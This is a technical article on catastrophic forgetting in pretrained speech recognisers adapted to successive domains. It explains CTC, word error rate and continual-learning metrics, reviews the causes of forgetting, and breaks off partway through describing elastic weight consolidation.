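# Catastrophic forgetting when pretrained speech models are adapted again and again: elastic weight consolidation compared with experience replay

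## Pretrained speech models, successive domains and measures of forgetting

Many automatic speech recognition systems, which convert speech into text, now start from a pretrained speech model, a large neural network already trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. Developers then adapt the model to a particular kind of speech, such as telephone calls, a regional accent, or a language that the original training hardly covered. Adaptation tends to improve accuracy on the new speech and reduce it on the old. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and it can build up over successive adaptations. Two standard remedies are elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier speech, and experience replay, which mixes a small store of old recordings into the new training data.

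### What a recogniser takes in and puts out

The input is a sound wave. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, resamples all audio to 16,000 values per second and cuts it into 30-second segments (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). It then measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows, starting a new window every 10 milliseconds. Each window gives a column of 80 numbers, called a frame, so a 30-second segment becomes 3,000 frames. The output is a string of tokens (letters or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) that join up into text.

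Training such a system has an awkward feature, which Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, puts at the start of his guide: the training data pair each clip with its transcript, but nobody has marked which frames belong to which letter. Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, introduced one way round this, CTC for short. An encoder, the part of the network that turns frames into more informative vectors, ends in a layer that gives every frame a probability for each token and for one extra symbol, the blank. To get text, the system merges repeated symbols and then drops the blanks. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, illustrate the rule with the word CAT: the frame strings CC-A-TT and -C-A-T-, where the dash is the blank, both reduce to it. (C-A-A-T would give CAAT, because the blank keeps the two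 As apart.) The probability of a transcript $y$ given the frames $x$, as Hao Tang writes it, is then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z\in B^{-1}(y)}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(z_t\mid x),$$

where $B$ is the merging-and-dropping rule and the sum runs over every frame string $z$ that reduces to $y$. With three frames and the transcript AT there are five such strings: AAT, ATT, A-T, -AT and AT-. Training raises their total probability, so the alignment never has to be known. The product treats frames as independent of each other given the audio. That makes CTC fast, but the output layer learns nothing about which letters tend to follow which, and Tabrej and colleagues note that CTC systems often need a separate language model to compete.

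Two of the pretrained models that recur in research on forgetting, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, are encoders of this sort. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) pretrain on speech without transcripts. They mask about half of the time steps and train the network to pick the true content of each masked step from a set that includes 100 decoys. The pretrained encoder outputs one vector for roughly every 20 milliseconds of sound, but no text. To turn it into a recogniser, they add an output layer with random weights and train with the CTC loss on transcribed speech. Ten minutes of transcribed speech can be enough for usable results on audiobook recordings. *WavLM* (2021) adds a denoising task to the masked prediction and raises the pretraining data to 94,000 hours. Because an encoder cannot transcribe speech after such pretraining alone, a study of forgetting in these models must first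 turn the encoder into a recogniser for some starting domain.

Whisper follows the other common design, the encoder-decoder. Here a second network, the decoder, produces the transcript one token at a time, each conditioned on the audio and on the tokens so far:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{u=1}^{U}p(y_u\mid y_1,\dots,y_{u-1},x).$$

The decoder learns a language model from the transcripts, but its output is slower because it must generate tokens one at a time. Whisper's decoder first produces a token for the language (one of 99 in training) and a token for the task (transcription or translation into English), then the text. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, in sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, and it works without further training.

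Whisper's training data never became public, according to *OLMoASR* (2025). The Open Whisper-style Speech Model (OWSM) is an attempt to reproduce Whisper's training with open-source tools and public data. Its third version used 180,000 hours from public corpora, about a quarter of Whisper's total, according to *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023). A single model can also combine CTC with a decoder. In *Continual Learning for Monolingual End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2021) train such a model on a weighted sum of the two losses, 0.3 for CTC and 0.7 for the decoder.

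### Fine-tuning, and where forgetting comes from

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on transcribed recordings from a new domain. A domain is a body of speech with its own speakers, channel, accent or language, and learning one domain is called a task. Sequential fine-tuning repeats this for each new domain without any safeguard against forgetting. Each gradient is computed only from the new recordings, so nothing stops training from changing weights that are important for recognizing earlier speech.

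Catastrophic forgetting was known long before large pretrained speech models. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on seventeen single-digit additions involving a one until it got them all right, then trained it on seventeen involving a two. After a single round of the new sums, the network no longer gave correct answers to the old ones. Performance fell even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. In a second experiment, with lists of paired items, the network learned both lists when it trained on them together but lost the first when it trained on them in turn. Changing the number of hidden units or the learning rate did not solve the problem satisfactorily. Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in models of recognition memory in 1990. The usual explanation is that a network stores everything in the same weights, so changing them for one purpose changes them for all. Researchers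 call the conflict between keeping old performance (stability) and learning the new domain (plasticity) the stability-plasticity dilemma. A neural network generalises because different inputs share weights, but this sharing also lets new training disrupt old knowledge. A lookup table avoids such disruption by storing each entry separately, and so cannot generalise. McRae and Hetherington argued in 1993 that prior training on richly structured data should soften the effect, since new items then resemble what the network already represents. Adapting pretrained speech models to successive domains is a demanding test of that argument.

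### The continual-learning setting

What one would like after $T$ domains is a single set of weights that does well on all of them at once. If $L_k(\theta)$ is the total loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on the training set of domain $k$, the goal is

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\bigl[L_1(\theta)+L_2(\theta)+\dots+L_T(\theta)\bigr].$$

Continual learning is the attempt to approach this goal when the earlier sets are gone or only a few recordings from each remain. Whisper's pretraining data, for example, were never available to outsiders. Kordt, Pekarek Rosin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hear Hesitation*, adapt Whisper to speech with hesitations and repetitions, partly from people with dementia. They observe that retraining on everything would have to start over each time new data arrived, and that privacy rules often forbid it. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2021) assume that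 the old validation sets are gone too, so a developer cannot check how much a given setting of a method protects the old domains before committing to it.

Experiments also differ in whether the system is told at test time which task an input belongs to. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, consider testing without this information both harder and more practical. If every utterance came with a reliable domain label, one could avoid forgetting altogether by storing a fine-tuned model for each domain and switching between them. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Continual Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, assume no such label. Some experiments fall between these two cases. In *CL-MASR*, a benchmark for adding languages to a speech recogniser, Della Libera, Mousavi and colleagues (2023) insert the correct language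 marker by hand when they test Whisper, so the model does not have to guess the language.

Adapting a model to a new domain within one language differs from adapting it to a new language. With a new accent, microphone or group of speakers, the vocabulary of output tokens stays the same and only the sound, and perhaps the choice of words, changes. That is enough to cause forgetting. The 2021 experiments of Vander Eeckt and Van hamme used only Dutch, with four tasks cut from a single corpus by country and dialect. A new language changes the target as well as the sound. Familiar tokens appear in unfamiliar sequences, some tokens are new or were rare before, and Whisper needs an additional language marker whose weights start from random values. Della Libera and colleagues chose ten languages that Whisper could not transcribe, including Kinyarwanda and Kabyle, with at most ten hours of training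 speech for each. The distinction between new domains and new languages is not always clear. In their 2026 study, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme added Netherlandic and then Belgian Dutch to an OWSM model pretrained on 151 languages. In a second experiment, they went from Belgian Dutch to strongly dialectal Flemish, which the original model transcribed very poorly.

### Word error rate

The basic measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). It compares the output with a reference transcript, finds the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other, and divides by the length of the reference:

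$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

with $S$ substituted, $D$ deleted and $I$ inserted words and $N$ words in the reference. Li, in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a set of course slides, takes the reference "pittsburgh is a city of bridge" and the output "pitts berger is city off bridge". Two substitutions, one insertion and one deletion over six words make 67%. Since insertions have no upper limit, WER can exceed 100%: seven wrong words against a three-word reference make 233%. For Chinese and Japanese, where word boundaries are unclear, Della Libera and colleagues count characters instead.

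WER also counts differences that no reader would mind as errors, such as the spelling of contractions. Radford and colleagues standardise the text before scoring, which cut Whisper's WER by up to half on several datasets. Standardisation is particularly important when measuring forgetting. A model fine-tuned on lower-case transcripts without punctuation will adopt that style everywhere, so its unstandardised WER on the old domain will rise even if it still recognises every word.

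### Measures over a sequence of domains

Researchers track a model through several tasks by testing it on every domain after each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, arranged the results in a matrix and defined the standard summary measures for accuracy, where higher is better. The versions below, from Della Libera and colleagues, are for WER, where lower is better. Let $W_{t,i}$ be the WER on domain $i$ after training on domain $t$. The numbers in the table below are invented. Domain 1 is read speech, which the pretrained model already handles, domain 2 is telephone calls and domain 3 is a dialect.

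| WER (%) | Read speech | Telephone | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10 | 24 | 29 |
| After fine-tuning on telephone | 16 | 14 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on dialect | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| Reference: separate model for each domain | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Reference: joint training on all three | 11 | 13 | 17 |

Average WER is the mean over all domains learned so far:

$$\mathrm{AWER}_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}W_{t,i},\qquad \mathrm{AWER}_3=\frac{25+20+18}{3}=21.0.$$

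Backward transfer (BWT) compares each earlier domain with its own WER at the time the model had just learned it:

$$\mathrm{BWT}_t=\frac1{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\left(W_{i,i}-W_{t,i}\right),\qquad \mathrm{BWT}_3=\frac{(10-25)+(14-20)}{2}=-10.5.$$

A negative value means forgetting, which here was an average rise of 10.5 percentage points, while a positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on the earlier domains.

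The remaining two measures concern plasticity. Intransigence (IM), a term from Chaudhry and colleagues, is the failure to learn a new task, with a jointly trained model as the yardstick. Forward transfer (FWT) is the help that earlier tasks give to the current one, and its yardstick is a model fine-tuned on that domain alone:

$$\mathrm{IM}_t=W_{t,t}-W^{\text{joint}}_{t},\qquad \mathrm{FWT}_t=W^{\text{separate}}_{t}-W_{t,t}.$$

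For the dialect, intransigence is 18 − 17 = 1 point, so the model learned it almost as well as joint training would allow. Forward transfer is 20 − 18 = +2 points, so the earlier telephone training helped. For the telephone domain, forward transfer is 14 − 14 = 0, as expected, because at the first adaptation sequential fine-tuning and the separate model are the same procedure from the same starting weights.

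A second model that never changes keeps the pretrained model's WERs of 10, 24 and 29. Their mean is 21.0, the same as the first model's, although the first model learned both new domains and lost much of its accuracy on read speech, while the second learned nothing. Backward transfer favours the frozen model, which scores a perfect 0. Only the measures of plasticity show its failure to learn. Its intransigence is 11 points on telephone calls and 12 on dialect, and its forward transfer is −10 and −9. Real methods can approach this behaviour. Della Libera and colleagues found that one relative of elastic weight consolidation forgot little but learned the new languages badly.

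### Reference points

Whether a WER of 18% on a dialect is good depends on how hard the dialect is, so the two reference rows provide comparisons. Training a separate copy of the model for each domain shows how well it can learn from that domain's recordings when no other domain affects its weights. These copies cannot forget earlier domains, but using them requires knowing which domain each utterance comes from. Joint training shows how well a single set of weights can do when all the data are available together. If joint training also did badly on the dialect, the cause would be the model's size or a conflict between domains, and preventing forgetting would not fix either problem.

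Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2021) treat sequential fine-tuning as the floor and joint training as the ceiling, and report the share of the gap in average WER that a method closes, which they call coverage. In the invented example the gap runs from 21.0 to 13.7, so a method that reached 17.3 would cover about half of it. Their joint training starts from the previous model and trains on current and past data together. Keeping all the data took about 27 gigabytes, as much storage as some 260 copies of their 105-megabyte model. In *Continual Speech Learning with Fused Speech Features*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper on six different speech tasks, and replay exceeded the joint-training ceiling on several of them; they point to conflicts between the gradients of different tasks.

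### Differences between published definitions

Published figures with the same name are not always comparable. Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the model's best result on a task, while backward transfer is measured from the result just after the model learned the task. In their example, accuracy on a task goes from 70% to 80%, then to 60% and 50%, so the drop is 30 points by the first method and 20 by the second. Kordt and colleagues report both measures, along with the average incremental WER, which is the average WER at each stage, averaged over all stages. In the invented example, the average WERs are 10, 15 and 21, so the average incremental WER is 15.3.

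The definition of forward transfer varies most. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined it as accuracy on a task before any training on it, relative to a network with random weights. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead compares with a separate model trained only on that task, much as the formula above does. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2021) use sequential fine-tuning as the baseline, so it scores zero. On that scale the frozen model would average −10.5, compared with −9.5 on the scale used here.

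The averages also depend on how a study counts the abilities a model started with. Della Libera and colleagues treat their ten original languages as a single task alongside ten new ones, so after the last step the original languages have one eleventh of the weight in the average WER. In their 2026 study, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme count English, German and Spanish as three tasks alongside two new ones, so the original languages have three fifths of the weight. A method that learns the new languages well but ruins the pretrained ones would therefore look tolerable in the first average but much worse in the second.

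## How fine-tuning on a new domain damages earlier performance

Fine-tuning raises the loss on old recordings by an amount that depends on how far the weights move and how steeply that loss rises in that direction. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) derives a short formula for this increase, which later papers on forgetting often refer to.

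### A formula for the damage

Let $\theta^{*}$ be the weights at the end of training on the old domain, $L_{\text{old}}$ the old loss, and $\Delta\theta$ the change that fine-tuning makes. For a small change,

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^{*}+\Delta\theta)\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^{*})+\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta^{*})^{\top}\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta .$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss at $\theta^{*}$. It measures curvature, or how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. If the old training reached a minimum, the slope there is zero and the middle term vanishes, so the old loss rises by about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}H\Delta\theta$. Moving twice as far in the same direction quadruples this increase.

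The rise in the old loss can depend heavily on the direction in which the weights move. Suppose a model has two weights, and changing them by $a$ and $b$ from their values at the end of the old training raises the old loss by $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$. Changing only the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while changing only the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.005, a hundred times less.

Now let the loss on the new domain be $(a+b-0.2)^2$, so that any pair adding up to 0.2 solves the new task perfectly. Gradient descent starts from $(0,0)$. The slope is always the same for both weights, so it ends at $(0.1,\,0.1)$, where the old loss is 0.505 higher than at the start. The pair $(0,\,0.2)$ also solves the new task perfectly and raises the old loss by only 0.02, even though it is further from the start. Gradient descent doesn't favor this pair because the new recordings contain no information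 about which of the two weights the old domain depends on.

In a real network $H$ also has off-diagonal entries, so the harm from moving one weight depends on how the others move. Mirzadeh and colleagues bound the damage by $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. The damage reaches this bound only if the weights move exactly along that direction. With millions of weights, a random move is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so the number of high-curvature directions probably matters more than the curvature of the worst one. *PLATE* (2026) concludes that updates should avoid the high-curvature directions of the old loss. However, $H$ is far too large to compute in full and hard to estimate without old data. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) replaces $H$ with the Fisher information,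 and elastic weight consolidation makes a similar substitution.

Some direct evidence from speech suggests that the direction of weight updates affects forgetting. GaLore saves memory during fine-tuning by confining each update to a small set of directions taken from the gradient. *CGaLore* (2026) adds curvature to guide the updates. On a pretrained recogniser, GaLore came close to full fine-tuning on the new tasks, but its backward transfer was −4.7 points, compared with −0.3 when curvature guidance was added.

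The formula makes two assumptions that are doubtful for pretrained speech models. It assumes first that the old loss is at a minimum. Whisper was trained on a huge mixture of recordings, so its weights need not minimize the loss for any single domain. When they don't, the slope term doesn't vanish, and fine-tuning can even improve performance on an old domain. The formula also assumes that the weights move only a short distance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that over larger distances the approximation "can be arbitrarily bad", but defend it with evidence that the loss of large networks is well behaved around its minima. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the bound is uninformative once the weights move far, but still finds a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting there.

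Even a good prediction of the loss would not give the word error rate. The loss can rise for a while without changing the transcript, because the correct token is still the most probable. Once a wrong token becomes more probable, an encoder-decoder model conditions the following tokens on the mistake, which can cause further errors.

### Shared tokens and the output layer

Whisper's collapse in CL-MASR happened entirely in the decoder, because Della Libera and colleagues froze the encoder. Two epochs of training on Kinyarwanda raised the average WER on the ten original languages from 11.6% to 148.8%. They suspect that Whisper's vocabulary is partly responsible, since all its languages share the same 51,865 tokens. Their WavLM recogniser, with a vocabulary of 4,887 mostly single-character tokens, forgot less. Its backward transfer under plain fine-tuning, averaged over the ten steps, was −54.7,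 against −84.6 for Whisper. This is only weak evidence that the vocabulary matters, because languages share characters too, the two models differ in design and pretraining, and WavLM started from a WER of 38.6%, so it had less accuracy to lose.

Recent work on text models suggests a more specific mechanism. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze parts of language models during training to see which part's movement caused the forgetting. The last layer of such a model holds one vector $w_t$ for each token $t$, its output embedding. If $h$ is the model's internal summary of the context and $p_t$ the probability it gives to token $t$, the gradient for that vector is

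$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=(p_t-1)\,h\ \text{ if } t \text{ is the correct token},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=p_t\,h\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

A token that never occurs in the new data is never the correct one, so every training step pushes its score down. Each push is small because the token's predicted probability, $p_t$, is small. But Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which turns small, steady gradients into nearly full-sized steps. When Han and colleagues froze the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients, forgetting fell by 31% to 51% in five settings, with no loss of learning. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference.

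They also found that a model forgot more when more of the old tokens were rare in the new data. In one 410-million-parameter model, loss on the old data rose by 0.04 after training on mathematics and by 0.66 after training on Korean. The output embeddings accounted for little of the forgetting when the new material was ordinary English instructions. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a speech model, but Whisper's decoder ends in the same kind of layer, and the CL-MASR experiments trained it with a version of Adam.

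An earlier study of Whisper fits this account well. Kwok, Yip and Chng (2024), in *Continual Learning Optimizations for Auto-regressive Decoder of Multilingual ASR systems*, also froze the encoder and made four changes to the training of the decoder:

- They started from A-GEM, a relative of experience replay that compares each new gradient with the gradient on stored old examples and removes the part that would raise the old loss. They stopped applying this correction to the token embeddings, because predictions depend on the lengths and angles of those vectors. After the small version of Whisper had learned Esperanto, its English WER was 16.5% instead of 18.2%.
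- They updated only the embeddings of special tokens and of tokens that occur in the new language. This lowered English WER from 15.5% to 15.0% in a version based on replay.
- They stopped the model from producing a new language marker in the middle of a transcript, where it could derail the words that followed. The reported gain is from 15.6% to 14.5%, although another of their results for the same combination of changes is 15.0%.
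- They checked the validation loss 32 times per epoch instead of once, so that the learning rate fell sooner. English WER dropped from 19.7% to 15.6%, and Esperanto hardly changed.

Kwok and colleagues' partial embedding update freezes the embeddings of word pieces the new language doesn't use and leaves the shared ones free to change. Its benefit must therefore come from preventing the drift in unused embeddings that Han and colleagues describe. Kwok and colleagues instead explain the method by saying that training on a new language overwrites the meaning of word pieces it shares with the old ones. Such overwriting may also matter, since a completely separate embedding layer for Esperanto lowered English WER by another half point, though this approach requires knowing the language in advance.

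In the main experiment, Kwok and colleagues trained Whisper large-v2 on ten new languages without specifying the language of the audio. Average WER on ten pretrained languages was 14.2% with experience replay and 12.4% with all four changes, and performance on the new languages was no worse. The replay baseline already included the faster cuts in learning rate, which had produced the largest single gain in the tests on English. The 1.8-point difference therefore comes from the other changes, including the switch from replay to A-GEM.

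Some of the damage comes from misidentifying the language. After plain fine-tuning on Esperanto, the small model's English WER rose from 14.6% to 69.0% when the testers supplied the language and to 90.6% when the model had to identify it. When uncertain, the adapted model tended to choose the new language. Elastic weight consolidation did little to correct this. It held English WER to 15.6% when the language was supplied, but when it was not, WER was 39.9%, compared with 18.3% for replay. Kwok and colleagues attribute this to the marker for the new language, which did not exist when the method scored the importance of each weight and so is not restrained by the penalty.

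### Transcript style and wording

*Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) reports a case in which a change in transcription style explains most of the apparent forgetting. Whisper models fine-tuned on British regional speech had a higher WER than the original model on a baseline set, but the gap closed after automatic corrections for style differences. Some real errors remained, such as one fine-tuned model transcribing "courtney" as "court name" and another transcribing "snowing" as "9".

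A change in style is harder to separate from a loss of ability when the model has learned a different task. In *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025), Whisper models fine-tuned to translate speech containing rare words could no longer transcribe Chinese at all. Such a model may still recognise the Chinese words and have lost only the tendency to write them in Chinese, but its error rate would be as high as if it could no longer recognise them.

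A new domain can bring new wording without new audio. *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026) adapts a recogniser built on a large language model to banking speech from the same collection as its original training data. The new domain was similar to the source domain and easier, with a WER of 8.0% before adaptation, against 12.8% on the source. Training on paired speech and text still worsened recognition on the source domain. Training on text alone, or on batches that mixed text with paired examples, improved recognition of banking speech and harmed source-domain recognition less.

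### Encoder or decoder

Forgetting depends partly on which layers are trained, so developers may be able to limit it by freezing some of them. *Updating Only Encoders Prevents Catastrophic Forgetting of End-to-End ASR Models* (Takashima, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2022) compares the effects of training different groups of layers. The recognisers were trained on LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, then adapted in three stages to recordings of English meetings. Updating the encoder brought most of the improvement on meetings with little damage to performance on audiobooks. In one model, the output layer held only 3.3% of the weights, but training it alone caused severe forgetting. The best compromise in that model was to train the large weight matrices of both encoder and decoder and freeze the embeddings and output layer. After the third stage, this gave a word error rate of 16.8%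 on meetings and 5.9% on clean audiobook speech, slightly better than the 17.4% and 6.0% from elastic weight consolidation applied to all the weights.

Updating only the encoder can help much more with some sequences of accents than with others. In *Rehearsal-Free Online Continual Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2023) trained a recogniser on American English and then on five other accents. When England came first and Ireland last, updating only the encoder lowered the average word error rate from 17.1% to 15.2%. When Ireland came first and Scotland last, the rate fell only from 16.3% to 15.7%. They also remark that in adaptation within one language the encoder is more prone to forgetting than the decoder, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to train only the encoder.

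The most recent test contradicts that advice more strongly. Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, adapted Whisper small to Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu, using about three and a half hours of speech. To compare the encoder and decoder, they used low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices that change a layer while its original weights stay fixed. With adapters only in the decoder, English WER rose from 15.7% to 18.3%, but the model learned Lelepa poorly, with a character error rate of 34.7%. With adapters only in the encoder, the Lelepa character error rate was lower, at 29.9%, but English WER rose to 31.3%, worse than the 26.2% after full fine-tuning. The initial English WER of 15.7% is high for Whisper on audiobooks, so differences in transcript format may account for some of these errors.

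Xiao and colleagues offer a reason, based on a layer-by-layer comparison of the model's internal activations before and after adaptation. For Bislama, an English-based creole, and for Nafsan, the changes were mostly in the later encoder layers. For Lelepa, they began in the early layers, which handle basic properties of sound. On this reading, adapting to Lelepa required changes to Whisper's basic sound processing, in layers that English also depended on. The comparison shows where each language changed the model but not which language changed it most, because they rescaled the curves for each language separately. Han and colleagues also warn that the size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. The adapter experiment is better evidence because it changes one half of the network at a time.

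These results are compatible if the damage occurs wherever the new material requires large changes. English meetings use familiar words in a different acoustic setting, so a small adjustment to the encoder is enough and the decoder can stay unchanged. Lelepa sounds unlike anything in the pretraining data, and because CL-MASR froze the encoder, only the decoder could learn. The size of the updates also matters, and Della Libera and colleagues trained the whole decoder, whereas Xiao and colleagues trained only adapters in it. Always freezing the same half of the network is therefore unlikely to work for every new domain. The evidence that the output layer contributes to the damage is more consistent, since this layer caused problems in 2022 and again in the experiments on Whisper and on text models.

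### What makes forgetting worse or milder

The cases so far range from a small loss to a complete collapse. The results below are all WERs after plain fine-tuning, and the two multilingual decoder experiments supplied the correct language.

| Study | New material | Old material tested | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Della Libera and colleagues | Kinyarwanda | Ten pretrained languages | 11.6 | 148.8 |
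| Kwok and colleagues | Esperanto | English | 14.6 | 69.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Lelepa | English | 15.7 | 26.2 |
| Vander Eeckt and Van hamme | Five English accents | American English | 17.3 | 19.4 |

Training on a new accent does far less harm than training on a new language. Distance between languages does not fully explain the damage, because Lelepa is much further from English than Esperanto is, yet training on Lelepa did less damage. The studies also differ in their training methods and the amount of new speech they used. Narrow training can be fairly harmless in a large general model. *Encode Once, Decode Never* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a seven-billion-parameter model for audio and text, to predict timestamps in English audiobooks. The model's score on a broad audio test fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. The largest drop was in questions about music, from 61.2% to 56.9%, although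 the new training data contained only speech.

In CL-MASR, nearly all the damage came with the first new language. Under plain fine-tuning, Whisper's average WER was 107.9% after the first new language and 106.5% after the tenth. Della Libera and colleagues suspected that the cause was the imbalance between long initial training and short adaptation, and tested this on WavLM. They trained one version on the ten original languages for 20 epochs and another for only two, then trained both on each new language for two epochs. Forgetting rose much less after the first new language in the balanced version, and they conclude that imbalance is the main cause. That may be too strong, because a model with only two epochs of initial training has less to forget. The longer initial training also gave the lower average WER overall, so shortening it would be a bad way to prevent forgetting.

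The order in which languages are added also affects the results. Della Libera and colleagues trained Whisper tiny, the smallest version, on the ten new languages in ten random orders. After the last language, average WER under plain fine-tuning was 116.3%, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points across the orders, compared with only 0.8 points under replay. Every order includes the same languages, so the spread does not come from some languages being harder than others.

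Curvature offers a partial explanation of why task order affects forgetting. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) measured, on image classifiers, the curvature of one task's loss in the direction of another task's gradient. This curvature depends on the order of the tasks, because moving from task A to task B can cross a flat part of A's loss even when the reverse move crosses a steep part of B's. But the orders with the highest total curvature produced the least forgetting, the opposite of what the quadratic formula suggests. There is still no simple rule for choosing a good order of languages.

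Training settings affect both the curvature of the minimum and how far the weights move. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared ordinary training with a regime designed to end in flatter minima, using dropout (randomly switching off units), small batches and a high learning rate that then decays. The tasks used images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Forgetting was 19.4 points with ordinary training on both tasks and 1.6 with the flatter regime on both. Using that regime only for the first task gave 4.8, and only for the second 12.5. People adapting Whisper can't change the first stage of training, which is the more influential one, but they can still control how far the weights move. A high learning rate moves them further, and the gain Kwok and colleagues got from cutting the learning rate sooner is consistent with this.

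### Less forgetting and better recognition of new speech

Zaiem, Parcollet and Essid (2024) found in *Less Forgetting for Better Generalization* that forgetting can make the new recogniser worse, so it matters even to a developer who cares only about the new domain. They fine-tuned two encoders pretrained on speech without transcripts, Data2Vec Base and XLSR-53, on ten hours of English or fifty hours of Danish. Some runs used ordinary fine-tuning, and others used low-rank adapters, elastic weight consolidation, or replay of the pretraining task on old audiobook recordings.

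Those three methods generally lowered the WER on the new training domain, and often lowered it more on speech recorded under other conditions. For XLSR-53 in Danish, replay reduced the WER from 11.0% to 9.3% on the training domain and from 30.4% to 23.6% on Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection with varied speakers and microphones. The replayed recordings were in English, which suggests that replay helped by preserving general knowledge of speech.

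To check whether forgetting was involved, Zaiem and colleagues saved the Data2Vec model after every epoch of English training and measured how well it could still predict masked stretches of speech, its pretraining task. They compared replay, adapters and elastic weight consolidation with the best ordinary fine-tuning method, which first trains only the new output layers and then the whole model. That baseline ended with about twice the pretraining loss of replay and six to seven times that of adapters or elastic weight consolidation. It also had the highest average word error rate of the four methods.

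The link between retaining pretrained knowledge and lower word error rate (WER) is only a correlation among four methods, and it is not perfect. Replay forgot more of the pretraining task than adapters or elastic weight consolidation, yet it had the lowest average WER in English with Data2Vec, at 24.3%, compared with 24.8% for adapters and 24.6% for elastic weight consolidation. A completely frozen encoder forgets nothing, but it had the highest average WER, at 33.4% for Data2Vec and more than 100% for XLSR-53. Retaining pretrained knowledge helped only when the encoder could still adapt to the new speech.

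## Elastic weight consolidation: how the penalty is built

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises each weight for moving away from its old value, and the penalty is steeper for weights that matter more to the old domain. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), with experiments on handwritten digits and Atari games. A large network can perform equally well with many different settings of its weights, so they expected a good solution for the new task to lie close to the old one. In the digit experiments, penalising all weights equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly.

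### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Suppose a model has learned domain A from data $D_A$ and must now learn domain B from $D_B$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of any weights $\theta$ in light of both:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B\mid D_A).$$

The term $\log p(D_B\mid\theta)$ is the negative of the ordinary training loss on the new domain, and $\log p(D_B\mid D_A)$ does not depend on the weights. The posterior after domain A, $p(\theta\mid D_A)$, contains all the information from the old recordings and serves as the prior for domain B.

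Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, gives the clearest derivation. If training on A ended at a minimum $\theta_A$, then

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_A)^{\top}H\,(\theta-\theta_A)+\text{constant}.$$

This is the quadratic estimate of forgetting again, now as part of the training objective. EWC replaces the Hessian $H$ with $N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of old examples and $F$ is the Fisher information, and keeps only the diagonal of $F$. Finally, it replaces $N_A$ with an adjustable number $\lambda$, the regularisation strength. The loss for the new domain becomes

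$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i})^2 .$$

If $L_{\text{new}}$ is an average over $N_B$ new examples, the derivation implies $\lambda=N_A/N_B$. For a model trained on 680,000 hours of speech and adapted on 12 hours, $\lambda$ would be about 57,000, which would probably keep almost every weight from changing. In practice, developers choose $\lambda$ by testing values on validation data.

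The procedure has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the current weights. These are the anchor weights $\theta_A$.
2. Run the model on recordings from the old domain without changing any weights. For each recording, compute the gradient of the log-probability of a transcript and square it separately for every weight. The average of these squares over the recordings is the Fisher score $F_i$.
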